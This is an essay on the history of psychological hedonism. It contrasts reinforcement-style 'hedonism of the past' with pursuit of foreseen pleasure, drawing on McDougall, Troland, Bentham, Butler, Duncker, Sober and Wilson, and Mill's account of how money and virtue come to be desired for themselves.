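# Hedonism of the past and hedonism of the future in theories of reinforcement

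## Pleasure as a cause of behavior and pleasure as its aim

Psychological hedonism is the claim that only pleasure and pain ultimately move people to act. It concerns how minds work, unlike ethical hedonism, which holds that only pleasure has value and only pain has disvalue. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham asserted both in the opening lines of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), where he placed mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain, and pleasure" that determine both what people ought to do and what they will do. The claim about what people will do is bold, because people sometimes want a pleasure but, through weakness of will, do nothing about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* entry therefore examines the more modest thesis that only pleasure or pain motivates us, whatever we then do.

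Pleasure can explain an action in two different ways. An earlier pleasure may have strengthened the tendency to act as the person now does, in which case the person need not have any pleasure in mind. Or the person may be acting to get a future pleasure. The philosopher Justin Garson pointed out in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* (2016) that Bentham's sentence fits either reading. It could mean that someone who desires a thing must believe that getting it will bring pleasure, or only that the desire does in fact bring pleasure and lasts for that reason. The psychologist William McDougall had drawn much the same distinction between theories of action in 1930, calling one side of it "a hedonism of the past", though Garson thought that nobody had yet recognized the ambiguity.

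The distinction is still used because reward clearly shapes the behavior of animals, people and now some computer programs, but it is much less clear what, if anything, they come to want as a result.

### Ultimate desires, instrumental desires and reinforcement

People want most things as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of someone who wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is the bar on Main Street. Together, the desire and the belief produce an instrumental desire to go to Main Street, which we would expect to disappear if the person heard that the bar had closed. Such chains of desires must start with an ultimate desire, which is a desire for something for its own sake, or they would run in a circle or go back forever.

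Under Garson's test, a desire is instrumental if and only if the agent's sole reason for having it is a belief that satisfying it will promote the satisfaction of another desire. Any desire that fails this test is ultimate. Satisfying one desire can promote the satisfaction of another by causing it, as the walk to Main Street leads to the coffee, or by being part of it, as when someone wants health because they think being healthy is part of being happy.

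Philosophers usually understand psychological hedonism as a claim about ultimate desires only. A hedonist can therefore agree that people want money, friends and the recovery of a sick relative, but holds that each of these desires depends on a belief about pleasure. Listing the many things people want does not refute this view.

Reinforcement is the strengthening of a response or desire by what follows or accompanies it. By this definition, reinforcement doesn't require any belief about its cause. An animal's response can grow stronger without the animal knowing why, and a person's desire can persist because it is pleasant even if the person has never connected its persistence with its pleasantness.

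### One press of a lever

Suppose a hungry rat has pressed a lever many times, got sugar each time, and now presses again. One explanation is that the sugar strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, so the sight now sets off the movement whether or not the rat has sugar in mind. Another is that the rat wants sugar and expects a press to produce it. A third is that the rat wants pleasure and expects the sugar to be pleasant, in which case it wants the sugar only as a means to pleasure.

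All of these accounts lead us to expect another press as long as the rat still likes sugar, but they lead to different expectations if it comes to dislike sugar. Before the next press, an experimenter lets the rat eat some sugar well away from the lever, then makes the rat ill so that it finds sugar repellent. The rat then returns to the lever, which temporarily delivers nothing.

If the rat presses only because of a strengthened link, it should at first press as readily as a rat that never fell ill. Its illness followed eating, not pressing, so nothing has weakened the link. The lever has to stay empty during the test because, if it delivered the now repellent sugar, the rat could learn from that to stop pressing. If the rat presses because it expects sugar and wants it, it should press less from the start, provided that the illness has changed how much it wants sugar. If it presses for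 the pleasure, it should also press less from the start, since it now expects sugar to be nasty.

Psychologists call this kind of test outcome devaluation. It can separate a habit from an action that depends on an expected outcome, but we could not tell from a drop in pressing whether the rat had wanted the sugar itself or the pleasure of eating it. To separate those two, we would need a rat that wanted sugar while expecting no pleasure from it, or one that wanted sugar only for the pleasure it expected.

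Not all of these explanations are hedonistic. The strengthened link is an example of hedonism of the past only if the *pleasure* of the sugar strengthened it. If sugar strengthens the link by nourishing the animal, however it tastes, the theory of reinforcement isn't hedonistic. A rat that wants sugar for its own sake is also not pursuing pleasure in the sense Bentham's followers meant.

### McDougall's three forms of hedonism

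McDougall set out his classification in *The Hormic Psychology*, the opening chapter of *Psychologies of 1930* (1930), a survey of rival schools edited by Carl Murchison. The word "hormic" comes from the Greek for impulse. McDougall, then at Duke University, held that each species inherits tendencies to seek certain kinds of goals, including food, mates, company and safety. In his view, progress toward a goal is pleasant and failure is painful, but the pleasure is a by-product of the striving, not its goal. He therefore objected to every form of hedonism. He classified the forms by whether they were teleological, meaning that they explain an action by the agent's foresight of a result. He called an explanation mechanistic if it refers only to earlier events and doesn't mention foresight.

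The hedonism of the past is mechanistic. McDougall attributed it to two American psychologists, Leonard Troland and Edward Thorndike, whose law of effect is its best-known statement. On their theory, as he described it, the pleasure that accompanies an activity "stamps in" that activity by altering the brain so that similar activity becomes more likely under similar conditions. Pain does the opposite. The rat with the strengthened link fits this description if pleasure caused the strengthening.

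Hedonism of the present is the view that the pleasure or pain of the moment prompts all action. McDougall thought this view ambiguous. It can mean, mechanistically, that a present feeling merely prolongs or alters the activity already going on, or, teleologically, that present pleasure prompts an effort to get more of the same and present pain an effort to be rid of it. He granted that people do try to prolong what is pleasant, but he rejected the view as a general theory because the striving for food, power or revenge comes before the feelings that accompany it and does not depend on them. A pleasant taste may keep a rat licking, but it cannot prompt the lever press that comes before the taste, unless the sight of the lever or the thought of sugar is already pleasant.

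The doctrine McDougall called traditional psychological hedonism holds that people perform every action to attain a pleasure or avoid a pain they foresee. This teleological doctrine is the hedonism of the future. McDougall had two main objections to it. First, people sometimes begin an action, and carry it through, while clearly expecting more pain than pleasure from it. Second, the doctrine cannot apply to animals, except perhaps the highest, so it would separate human from animal action in a way that is hard to reconcile with the evolution of one from the other. The second objection is weaker, because McDougall himself credited animals with some awareness of their goals, however dim. He therefore could not rule out foresight in animals altogether, and had to suppose that they foresee food, for example, but not the pleasure of eating it. That supposition needs to be tested by experiment.

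In a footnote he renamed two of the three "mechanistic hedonism" and "teleological hedonism". He also suggested there that hedonism had seemed able to explain the whole animal kingdom because its defenders used foreseen pleasure to explain what people do and past or present pleasure to explain what animals do, without noticing that they had changed theories.

### Troland's theory

McDougall and Troland both used the name "hedonism of the past". Troland, who taught at Harvard, twice applied it to his own theory in "Motivation", the last chapter of Murchison's volume. In his conclusion he contrasted it with a hedonism "of the present or the future". The full set of three labels is therefore Troland's, since McDougall had spoken of the "traditional" doctrine. McDougall's account of the theory cites Troland's book *The Fundamentals of Human Motivation* (1928), and the label may well have come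 from Troland.

Troland began with the senses. Some of them respond to things that generally benefit the animal or its species, and he called these beneceptors; sweet taste is a leading case, along with the taste and smell of good food and erotic sensation. Nociceptors respond to harm, and include pain, bitterness and the pangs of an empty stomach. Sight, hearing and touch are mostly neutral. An animal in a new situation responds more or less at random. When a response coincides with beneception, or comes shortly before it, the nerve pathways that produced the response conduct more easily afterwards, and the same response becomes likelier. Nociception makes them conduct less easily. Troland called this backward influence "retroflex action" and wrote it as a simple equation:

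dC/dt = kB

Here C is the conductance of the pathways, B is the degree of beneception (negative for nociception) and k is a constant. Neutral sights and sounds can gain the same effect by association, so something an animal saw while in pain can later suppress its behavior as the pain did.

Feeling came in with a second equation. Troland proposed that the pleasantness of experience at any instant, *a*, is proportional to the rate at which conductance is changing in the part of the cortex on which consciousness depends:

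a = k dc/dt

where c is the average conductance of the connections active there, and k is again a constant. Rising conductance feels pleasant, falling conductance feels unpleasant, and steady conductance feels like nothing in particular. If we add up the pleasantness over a stretch of time, the total is proportional to the net change in conductance over that stretch. The strength of a person's tendency to act in some way is then proportional to all the pleasure, less all the displeasure, that has gone with acting that way over the person's life.

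Oddly, this theory implies that a response practiced to the limit should bring little further pleasure, because conductance has almost stopped rising, even though the tendency to respond is then strongest. It also implies that past pleasures may lead a person to choose something unpleasant now, with no prospect of pleasure later. Troland welcomed this implication and thought it let a hedonist explain Joan of Arc's choices.

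It is less clear that pleasure causes behavior in Troland's theory. McDougall described pleasure in the theory as acting on the brain, but Troland more cautiously called present feeling "merely an index" of a change that builds up over time. Stimulating the beneceptors raises the conductance, and pleasure varies with that rise. Removing the feelings from the account would not change its predictions about behavior.

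Troland also argued for a hedonism of the past on the grounds that causes come before their effects. A scientific theory, he wrote, has no place for "final causes", meaning ends that somehow draw events toward them, and a hedonism of the past places the determinants of action before the act. This argument works only against the view that tomorrow's pleasure causes today's act, which McDougall had already rejected in the same volume. McDougall wrote that the cause is "not the future event foreseen, but the foreseeing of it", and the foreseeing happens in the present. An expectation of pleasure comes before the act, just as a stamped-in tendency does, so the order of cause and effect gives no reason to choose between them.

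### Later uses of the name

*The Future of Work Motivation Theory* (Steers, Mowday and Shapiro, 2004), a history of ideas about why employees work, reports that the psychologist Gordon Allport applied "hedonism of the past" to a wider group of theories in 1954. The group included the drive and reinforcement theories, such as those of Thorndike and Clark Hull, that replaced instinct theories from about the 1920s. In these theories, Steers and colleagues explain, people tend to repeat actions that led to positive outcomes and drop actions that led to negative ones. They contrast this with Victor Vroom's 1964 expectancy theory, in which employees weigh possible courses of action and choose the one they believe will lead to the rewards they value most.

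That summary replaces felt pleasure with "positive outcomes". In this looser sense, the name can cover things that may feel nothing. An agent is anything that chooses actions in response to its situation, whether a rat, a person or a computer program. In reinforcement learning, a branch of computing, an algorithm uses a number called the reward signal to adjust an artificial agent's behavior. The rule by which the agent chooses its actions, often a neural network, is called its policy. Calling the number a reward does not imply that the agent enjoys it or is trying to get it.

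### How both explanations can hold

A hedonism of the past and a hedonism of the future conflict when each claims to explain every action in full, but both may be right about a single action. McDougall accepted that people remember the pleasures and pains of past activities, form expectations from them, and choose their means accordingly, though he denied that this gives them their goals. Troland likewise held that past experience controls the direction of anticipation. The rat may have learned from earlier sugar that the lever yields sugar and that sugar is pleasant, and may now press for the pleasure. Past pleasure would then explain how the rat came to press for pleasure, while the pleasure it expects would explain this particular press.

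According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on altruism, the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz argue that learning from reward can give an organism new desires, including an ultimate desire for someone else's well-being. So past pleasure may have produced an agent that now aims at pleasure, but to show that it did, we need evidence of what the agent expects and wants as well as a record of its rewards.

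## The view that people act for the pleasure they foresee

The sentence about "two sovereign masters" fits a hedonism of the past as well as a hedonism of the future. But in a later chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, on motives, Bentham argued that nobody can act on a motive without looking past the action to its consequences. Suppose a fire breaks out next door and you run from your house. Some of your motives already exist as you run, namely the fire, your belief that it will spread, and the pain you feel at the thought of burning. Others exist only "in prospect", above all the pain you would feel if you stayed. The present pain moves you directly, but Bentham held that it arises from the pain in prospect, and that the motive on which the others depend is always the prospect of gaining or keeping some pleasure, or of ending or preventing some pain.

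Motives often conflict. Bentham called those that favor an action "impelling" and those that oppose it "restraining", and he made the value of a pleasure to a person depend on its intensity, its duration, its certainty and how soon it will come. Together these ideas describe someone who compares what each course of action offers and chooses the best. The Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker (1941), in *On Pleasure, Emotion, and Striving*, found the sharpest statement of hedonism in Immanuel Kant, who thought that duty could move people too but explained all their natural desires by pleasure. Kant wrote that a man who wants gold to spend does not care whether it came from a mountain or from sand, and that a man who cares only for enjoyment likewise asks only how much pleasure he will get and for how long.

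The calculation need not be correct, because the theory depends only on what the person expects. Someone who steps into a scalding shower may have expected pleasant warmth, to use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on hedonism. One argument for the theory is that it is simple, because a single kind of motive would account for everything people do. But according to the entry, someone could stretch survival or self-improvement to cover every case in the same way. A hedonist therefore needs cases in which it is hard to see any motive except pleasure.

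### Cases that favor the hedonist

Duncker looked for such cases. In his essay, which Mary Henle edited after his death, a hedonist debates a "hormist", Duncker's word for someone who, like McDougall, sees pleasure as a by-product of striving. He tried to make both speakers as intelligent as he could.

A hedonist might cite a little girl who was crying because she could not go on a ride and became happy again when he gave her a piece of candy. A ride and a piece of candy have nothing in common except that both are pleasant, so if one can replace the other, it seems that she wanted the ride for its pleasantness. The hedonist admits that she may simply have forgotten the ride, but adds that adults often accept such substitutes without forgetting what they first wanted. However, the candy may have satisfied a separate desire for candy, which replaced the desire for the ride. People also refuse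 many substitutes. A father waiting for news of his daughter's operation would not exchange her recovery for an equally pleasant evening at the theater. A hedonist might say that the father doubts the evening would be as pleasant if she died, but the obvious explanation for that doubt is that he cares about her.

The gourmet who works up an appetite in order to enjoy satisfying it is harder to explain away. The food would be the same without the appetite and would taste much the same, so the appetite adds little except the pleasantness of eating. Duncker's hedonist also knows a boy who would stick a leg out of bed on cold nights because he so liked feeling it get warm again. In these cases pleasure cannot be a mere by-product, because the person creates the desire for the sake of the pleasure.

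Duncker's hedonist takes another example from Joseph Butler, an Anglican bishop and a critic of hedonism. A man does laborious work for the promise of a great reward without knowing what the reward will be. He cannot have an appetite for that particular thing, so the hedonist concludes that only its pleasantness can attract him. But the man might expect the reward to help satisfy any of the desires he already has, as money would, and the hedonist concedes this with some irony. The example is good evidence that people can work toward their own good in general, but weaker evidence that they think of that good only as pleasure.

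### Butler's stone

Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, published in 1726, accepted that people have a general desire for their own happiness, which he called self-love, but denied that it is all that moves them. They also have particular appetites and passions, such as hunger, ambition, revenge and love of a friend, and these aim at the things themselves. His argument runs roughly as follows:

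1. People get pleasure from some things and not from others. They enjoy eating food, for example, but not swallowing a stone.
2. They would get no more pleasure from the one than from the other if they did not already have an appetite for it.
3. So the appetite comes before the pleasure, and what it aims at is the food.

If this argument holds for appetites generally, hedonism of the future is false, because the pleasures that people supposedly pursue exist only if people also want things other than pleasure for their own sake.

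Joel Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, applied the argument to a story, perhaps apocryphal, about Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln told a fellow passenger on a coach that all men do good from selfish motives, then stopped the coach to lift some piglets out of the mud. He said he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left their mother worrying. Feinberg argued that the rescue could not have brought Lincoln peace of mind unless he had already cared about the pigs.

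The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in *Hedonism and Butler's Stone* (1992) that Butler's conclusion does not follow. Suppose a desire for food leads someone to eat, and eating brings pleasure. This does not explain why the person wanted food. They may have wanted it because they wanted pleasure and believed that food would provide it. The desire for food would still come before the pleasure, as Butler thought, but it would be instrumental. The order of events therefore cannot show that the desire was ultimate, which is what Butler needed to show.

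The second premise is also open to doubt. Butler wrote that the pleasure requires a "prior suitableness" between the object and the passion, but food may suit a person, in the sense that it will please them, before they have any desire for it. As Duncker's hedonist observes, children keep discovering pleasures they did not know existed, and they desire more afterwards. Bentham wrote in a note that hunger and thirst are less a desire for a particular pleasure than a desire to remove a pain. If so, the appetite that Butler placed before the pleasure of eating would itself be a desire for relief. Squealing animals may likewise have upset Lincoln much as a loud alarm would, and he may have wanted only to stop being upset.

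Butler's argument defeats one common reason for believing in hedonism, that people usually feel pleasure when they get what they want. Feinberg borrowed a comparison from the psychologist William James to make this point. An ocean liner burns coal all the way across the Atlantic, but burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage. The comparison gives no reason to think that pleasure is never the purpose of an action.

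Butler also warned that people who are too intent on their own happiness will miss much of it. Feinberg developed this into an argument about an imaginary man named Jones, who wants only to be happy. Jones finds nature boring, hears music as noise, dislikes every sport and has no interest in other people, so he finds nothing to be happy about. Feinberg concluded that since some people are happy, they must have strong desires for things other than happiness. But Jones both has a single ultimate desire and is unable to enjoy almost anything, and Feinberg assumed that anyone with the first trait would have the second. Someone who wanted only to be happy but had an ordinary capacity to enjoy things like warm baths might be quite happy.

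### Acting in expectation of pain

McDougall objected that people sometimes act expecting more pain than pleasure. Duncker's hormist supports this with the example of an atheist who shoots a dictator to save his nation, certain that he will die for it and get no reward after death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of a dying person who fights to stay alive while fully aware that the time left will hold much pain and little or no pleasure.

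A hedonist might say that the assassin looks forward to a moment of pride or, more plausibly, that he expects a lifetime of shame if he does nothing, since a short life can contain less misery than a long one. We could test this by offering him a drug that would make him forget the dictator and live contentedly abroad. If he ultimately cared only about his own future feelings, he ought to take it. If he refuses, the hedonist may answer that the idea of taking the drug disgusts the assassin. That could well be true, but since the drug would remove any future shame, this answer explains his refusal by how he feels now about an idea, not by a feeling he expects to have. The hedonist has therefore replaced hedonism of the future with hedonism of the present.

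McDougall's own essay provides a basis for answering his other objection, that the theory breaks the continuity between animals and people. In the version reprinted as a supplementary chapter of *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, he remarked that the power of foresight has developed steadily until it has become man's most striking characteristic. If foresight can develop gradually, so can acting for foreseen pleasure, without a sudden break in evolution. The objection is stronger against the claim that people act *only* for foreseen pleasure. Animals that cannot foresee pleasure still look for food and protect their young, and it would be surprising if people had inherited none of the tendencies that make animals do this.

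### Pleasant thoughts and thoughts of pleasure

Bentham's runner feels pain at a thought that is also *about* a pain, but a thought can be painful without being about a pain. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore similarly distinguished a pleasant thought from the thought of a pleasure, using the example of someone who wants a glass of port. The idea of drinking the port may please this person now, and that pleasure may help cause the desire. Moore was even willing to grant that some present pleasure is among the causes of every desire. But the person may be thinking only of the port. The pleasure of drinking it does not exist yet, and it cannot be what they want unless they have it in mind as well.

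A pleasant thought therefore supports only hedonism of the present, because hedonism of the future requires the thought of a future pleasure. The difference matters when people think about one another. A mother may find the thought of her son's recovery delightful, and that delight may help keep her at his bedside all night, even though she has not thought about how she will feel when he is well. Her delight would then be a cause of her staying, but this would not show that she stays in order to feel delight.

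Duncker doubted that the pleasantness of a desired thought is an actual pleasure. On a walk, with no strawberries in prospect, he asked a friend whether the idea of eating a plateful of them was pleasant. The friend said it gave him actual pleasure. Duncker asked whether he would rather have this pleasant image or a real plateful, and then supposed that only the less attractive berries were left. The friend said he would keep choosing the real ones as long as they were at all pleasant. Since no real pleasure was small enough to match the imagined one, Duncker concluded that the imagined one was a different kind of state rather than a weak pleasure. He called it an "empathetical" feeling, which arises when we put ourselves into a situation that we know we are not in. He also described an explorer dying of thirst in the desert, for whom the image of drinking is torture.

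The strawberry test is flawed because Duncker judged how pleasant the image was by what his friend would choose, which assumes that his friend would choose whatever gave him more pleasure. If the friend simply wanted strawberries, he would take a poor strawberry over the most delightful daydream, and we could not infer from his choice how pleasant the daydream was. The explorer example avoids this difficulty, but Duncker noticed that the misery of thirst might mask a real pleasure in the image.

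If Duncker was nevertheless right, hedonism of the present also loses much of its support, because many attractive thoughts would involve no actual pleasure. Its defenders could still point to people who enjoy looking forward to something they are sure to get, which he counted as a real pleasure, and to people who suffer from lacking what they want.

### Parents who care and parents who want to feel good

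In *Unto Others* (1998), Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson asked which kind of motive natural selection was more likely to have given parents. Garson presents their argument as a comparison of two designs. The altruistic parent has an ultimate desire for the child's welfare. The hedonistic parent has ultimate desires only about their own pleasure and pain, but enjoys caring for the child and expects to enjoy it. A parent with both kinds of ultimate desire would count as an altruist, since the hedonist claims that nobody wants another person's welfare for its own sake.

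Sober and Wilson argued that the hedonistic and altruistic designs would both have been available to our ancestors, because both use the same equipment of beliefs and desires. They would also take about as much energy to run, since representing the proposition that *you* eat ice cream should use no more calories than representing the proposition that *I* do. The altruistic design should be more reliable, because an altruistic parent's desire to care for a child does not depend on believing that it is pleasant. Hedonistic parents will lose that desire if they stop believing this, as they may well do when getting up for the fourth time in one night.

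The philosopher Stephen Stich replied in 2007 that the hedonistic parent's belief that care brings pleasure might be so fixed that no evidence could change it. The parent would then keep the belief through any number of bad nights, and would look after the child as reliably as the altruist. If both designs lead to the same behavior, natural selection would not favor either. Stich also pointed out that the better design does not always evolve.

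Garson accepted this last point but thought the argument could still serve as one piece of evidence among others. He answered that the fixed belief makes the hedonistic parent more reliable, but still less reliable than the altruist. The hedonistic parent needs an ultimate desire for pleasure, the fixed belief, and an instrumental desire for the child's welfare, while the altruist needs only an ultimate desire for the child's welfare. A mutation might, for example, stop the fixed belief from developing, which would not affect the altruist. Garson added that even very small differences in fitness can have major consequences over a long period of evolution.

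But counting parts is a poor guide to reliability unless we know how often each part fails. A mutation could also stop the altruist's desire from developing, and we have no obvious way to tell whether that desire is less likely to fail than a fixed belief. The hedonist's desire for pleasure would already be in place for other purposes, such as getting the parent to eat. And in a small population, chance can easily outweigh a very small advantage. Sober and Wilson's argument gives us some reason to expect that parents care about their children directly, but evidence about how parental motives actually develop would be stronger. Even if the argument succeeds, it is compatible with theories like Garson's own, in which pleasure maintains a desire without being its aim.

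### Duncker's answer to both sides

Duncker thought that the hedonist and the hormist were each right about different cases. He separated a desire from the condition that causes it. Low blood sugar makes a person want a steak and makes the steak pleasant to eat, but the condition is a lack of food, not a search for pleasure, so the hormist is right about the underlying cause. The desire, however, is for the experience of eating the steak, and its pleasantness is part of what the person looks forward to. A gourmet aims at the pleasantness itself.

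Love for a child or devotion to a cause is different because the enjoyment arises from the person's own attitude. To tell the cases apart, Duncker asked whether people can deliberately produce the source of an enjoyment in order to have the enjoyment. They can work up an appetite for dinner, but a mother who set out to love her son in order to enjoy his successes would damage both the love and the enjoyment. Similarly, people seek wine for the experience of drinking it, but those who fight for a good cause do not seek its victory for the experience of hearing the news. Duncker argued that a hedonist who calls this contrast an illusion would have to explain why people have the illusion about the victory and not about the wine.

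Duncker proposed a scale that runs from "hedonoid" cases, such as wine and toothache, to "hormoid" ones, such as love and the pain of its frustration. Both kinds of motive can act on a person at once. Someone who badly wants to join a group of friends at a party, and keeps failing, may eventually want only to stop feeling left out, and so give up trying. Duncker suspected that each side had built its theory on the examples it liked best. Hedonists tended to write about the pleasures of the senses and of art. McDougall, according to a Duke professor Duncker had met, had little appreciation of either but had been a great golfer.

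On this account, hedonism of the future explains some actions but not all. The gourmet is a convincing example of someone who acts for foreseen pleasure. The evidence that people also act for other ends is weaker, because Duncker relied on introspection, and people can more easily tell by introspection what they have in mind than how they came to want it. A devotion that now feels like an end in itself may have begun as a means to pleasure, which is how John Stuart Mill explained the love of money and of virtue.

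## Mill on how money and virtue come to be desired for themselves

John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian like Bentham, took up the psychology of desire to settle a question in ethics. In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861) he wanted to show that happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing desirable as an end. He accepted that nobody can prove an ultimate end in the ordinary way. The only evidence that something is desirable, he argued, is that people do desire it, much as the only proof that something is visible is that people see it. His argument therefore required that people desire happiness and never desire anything else except as a means to it.

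Mill took the first fact to be obvious. The second looks false because, as he admitted, people desire virtue "no less really than pleasure". A single ultimate desire for something other than happiness would refute him. Mill replied by explaining how people acquire such desires and arguing that desires acquired this way are still desires for happiness.

### From means to end

Mill wrote that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles". People first want it for what it will buy. Spending it brings them many kinds of pleasure, and by association the money itself becomes attractive. The desire to have money often becomes stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing while the desires for the things it buys fade. An old man with few wants, for example, may guard his savings more jealously than he did when he was young and wanted more.

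Power and fame become attractive in much the same way, but they are less clear examples because each seems to bring some immediate pleasure. Mill thought that people were still drawn to them mainly because power and fame help enormously in getting whatever else they want. Since both are associated with so many desires, the desire for them can become stronger than any other.

Mill thought that virtue also began as a means. People originally desired it only because it led to pleasure and especially because it protected them from pain. A child might at first tell the truth to avoid a scolding, then grow into an adult who hates to tell even a lie that nobody could discover. Mill welcomed this change and held that a mind is not in the right state until it loves virtue for itself, even on an occasion when virtue does no good. He argued that the love of money, power or fame often makes a person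 harmful to others, whereas nothing makes a person as great a blessing to them as the love of virtue. He concluded that a utilitarian should tolerate those other desires up to a point and cultivate the love of virtue as far as possible.

Mill also thought that people would lead poor lives, with few pleasures, if they could not acquire new desires in this way. The pleasures they acquire by association can last longer than those they start with, fill more of a lifetime and even be more intense.

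### Parts of happiness

Mill maintained that people desire only happiness. He said that money is at first a means of getting some of the things that make up happiness, but becomes "part of" the happiness of the person who loves it. He compared it with music and health. Someone who wants to hear music wants the music itself, not "a collective something termed happiness" to which music would add. Mill called happiness "a concrete whole" and regarded music, health and the rest as its parts, so that to desire happiness is to desire these things.

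The miser's desire for money is then no longer instrumental. Mill's lover of virtue needs no belief about happiness, unlike someone who wants health because they think it is part of being happy. The lover of virtue wants virtue "without looking to any end beyond it", so the desire is ultimate by Garson's test. Mill therefore accepted that people have ultimate desires for things we would not ordinarily call pleasures.

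But if a person's happiness is just the collection of things they want as ends, it is trivial to say that people want only happiness. If someone wanted coral reefs to survive as an end in itself, the reefs' survival would be part of that person's happiness, and no desire could count against the theory. Mill avoided this by holding that something becomes part of a person's happiness only if the person finds it a pleasure or finds its absence a pain. Whether his theory is hedonistic, and in what sense, depends on how this condition works.

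### Will and habit

Mill expected critics to object that a person of firm character acts on a purpose without thinking of any pleasure in it, and persists even when the pleasure has dwindled or pursuing the purpose brings more pain than pleasure. Mill agreed, and explained this by distinguishing will, which is active, from desire, which is a state of "passive sensibility". Will begins as an offshoot of desire but can become independent of it through habit. After that, people often desire a thing only because they will it.

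Habit can work without awareness, as when someone notices an action only after doing it. It can also work against a person's considered preference, as when someone continues a harmful indulgence, or carry out a settled intention, as Mill thought it did in reliably virtuous people. In all these cases some desire came first. To create a virtuous will in people who lack one, we have to make them think of virtue as pleasant or of its absence as painful. "Will is the child of desire", Mill wrote, but once habit has confirmed it, it acts "without any thought of either pleasure or pain". He valued this independence because feelings are unreliable and people need to be able to count on one another. But he insisted that such a habit is good only as a means.

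This part of the chapter comes closest to hedonism of the past. Pleasure and pain helped to form the will, which now works without any pleasure, felt or foreseen. But unlike the stamped-in tendencies in Troland's theory, Mill's confirmed will can involve a clear idea of what the person is trying to do.

Such a will is probably no different from a desire. Suppose a woman has kept her promises for forty years and still does so deliberately, but no longer gets any satisfaction from it. Most of us would say she wants to keep them. If she has no further purpose in keeping them, this would be an ultimate desire by Garson's test, and pleasure would no longer support it. Mill could deny this only by reserving the word "desire" for cases in which the thought of the object pleases.

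### Gay, Hartley and James Mill

Mill's explanation of the love of money was already 130 years old. It comes from John Gay, a clergyman who taught briefly at Cambridge and spent most of his life in a country parish (Schneewind, 2012, *John Gay*). Gay's dissertation on the principle of virtue prefaced a 1731 translation of a Latin treatise on the problem of evil.

Gay was answering the philosopher Francis Hutcheson, who believed that an inborn "moral sense" makes people take pleasure in contemplating benevolence. As Ernest Albee explained in *A History of English Utilitarianism* (1902), Hutcheson's main argument was that we approve of kindness even when we gain nothing from it, so our approval cannot come from self-interest. Hutcheson also denied that kind people act for the pleasure of being kind. Most of his opponents replied that people are less unselfish than he believed.

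In reply, Gay granted that approval of virtue can feel immediate and involve no calculation, but he denied that this made it inborn. Some people love money as strongly as others love virtue, and nobody thinks they were born loving it. They noticed the advantages of money, began to take pleasure in having it, and then dropped the steps in between, so that money and happiness were joined directly in their minds. The connection remains even after money has stopped contributing to their happiness. Gay's comparison shows that a motive can feel basic without being inborn, but we would need evidence about how children come to care about right and wrong to show that the love of virtue actually develops in this way.

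The physician David Hartley turned Gay's suggestion into a general theory of the mind. According to the encyclopedia article *Gay, John (1699–1745)*, Hartley named Gay's claim about association as the origin of his *Observations on Man* (1749). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hartley* describes two major additions, one of which was a physical basis. Hartley adapted Isaac Newton's speculation that nerves carry vibrations, and he used "association" first for a process in the nervous system and then for the linking and fusing of thoughts and feelings. Nobody at the time could test this physiology.

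Hartley also explained how acquired motives give rise to further ones. He derived six kinds of "intellectual" pleasures and pains from simple sensations: imagination, ambition, self-interest, sympathy, theopathy (feelings toward God) and the moral sense. Someone who mainly pursues ambition will find discontents that more ambition cannot cure, and may turn to a more calculating self-interest. When that fails too, the person may turn to sympathy, which then changes what they see as their own interest. Hutcheson had thought the moral sense was innate, but Hartley's account made it a product of learning. Hartley also gave an unusually full account of how people learn skilled actions, in which movements that once needed attention become automatic with practice. Mill's account of will and habit follows a similar pattern.

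James Mill, John Stuart's father, took up the theory in his *Analysis of the Phenomena of the Human Mind* (1829). He made little use of vibrations and concentrated on ideas. He thought that having the idea of a pleasure and having a desire were two names for the same thing. He also explained why a means can attract people more than the pleasures it brings. Wealth, power and dignity are only remote causes of pleasure, but each is associated with far more pleasures than a particular meal or concert is. John Stuart relied on both ideas in *Utilitarianism*. In an 1869 preface to the *Analysis*, he wrote that Hartley's book was, by comparison, "little more than a sketch, though an eminently suggestive one".

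The psychologist Leo Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, remarked that associationists said little about the role of motives in learning. But they wrote a good deal about how learning gives people new motives. Later in the nineteenth century, Herbert Spencer and Alexander Bain used the same two ideas, pleasure and association, to explain how animals learn new movements.

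### What keeps the miser's desire going

Mill's account of the miser can be read in two ways. On one reading, the miser still wants money because the idea of having it is pleasant. On the other, pleasure explains only how the desire arose. If he became so depressed that the thought of his gold no longer pleased him, he should lose interest in getting more on the first reading, but might want it as badly as ever on the second.

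Several sentences in the chapter favor the first reading. Mill wrote that nobody can desire a thing except "in proportion as the idea of it is pleasant", which makes the strength of a desire depend on how pleasant its object seems now. He also said that a person who got no pleasure from having virtue and no pain from lacking it "would not love or desire virtue", except for its other benefits. Mill would have had no reason to say this if pleasure were only the origin of the desire.

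It is unclear from these sentences what kind of pleasure Mill had in mind. Taken alone, his remarks about pleasant ideas express a hedonism of the present. But Mill also wrote that a lover of money "is made, or thinks he would be made, happy by its mere possession", which suggests that the miser looks forward to a pleasure. Mill passed from one claim to the other without comment, but the first can be true without the second, because a desire can give pleasure without any prospect of fulfillment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a fan who enjoys wanting to be a hobbit. A clerk might likewise enjoy dreaming of a fortune while knowing that he will never have one.

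Some of the evidence for the second reading comes from Mill's account of how these desires began. He said that money was "once desired as an instrument" and is now desired for its own sake, and that virtue too was at first only a means. These remarks fit either reading, because a person can want something for its own sake while the pleasantness of the idea sustains the desire. The passage on will is better evidence, since Mill said there that a purpose can outlast the pleasure in it.

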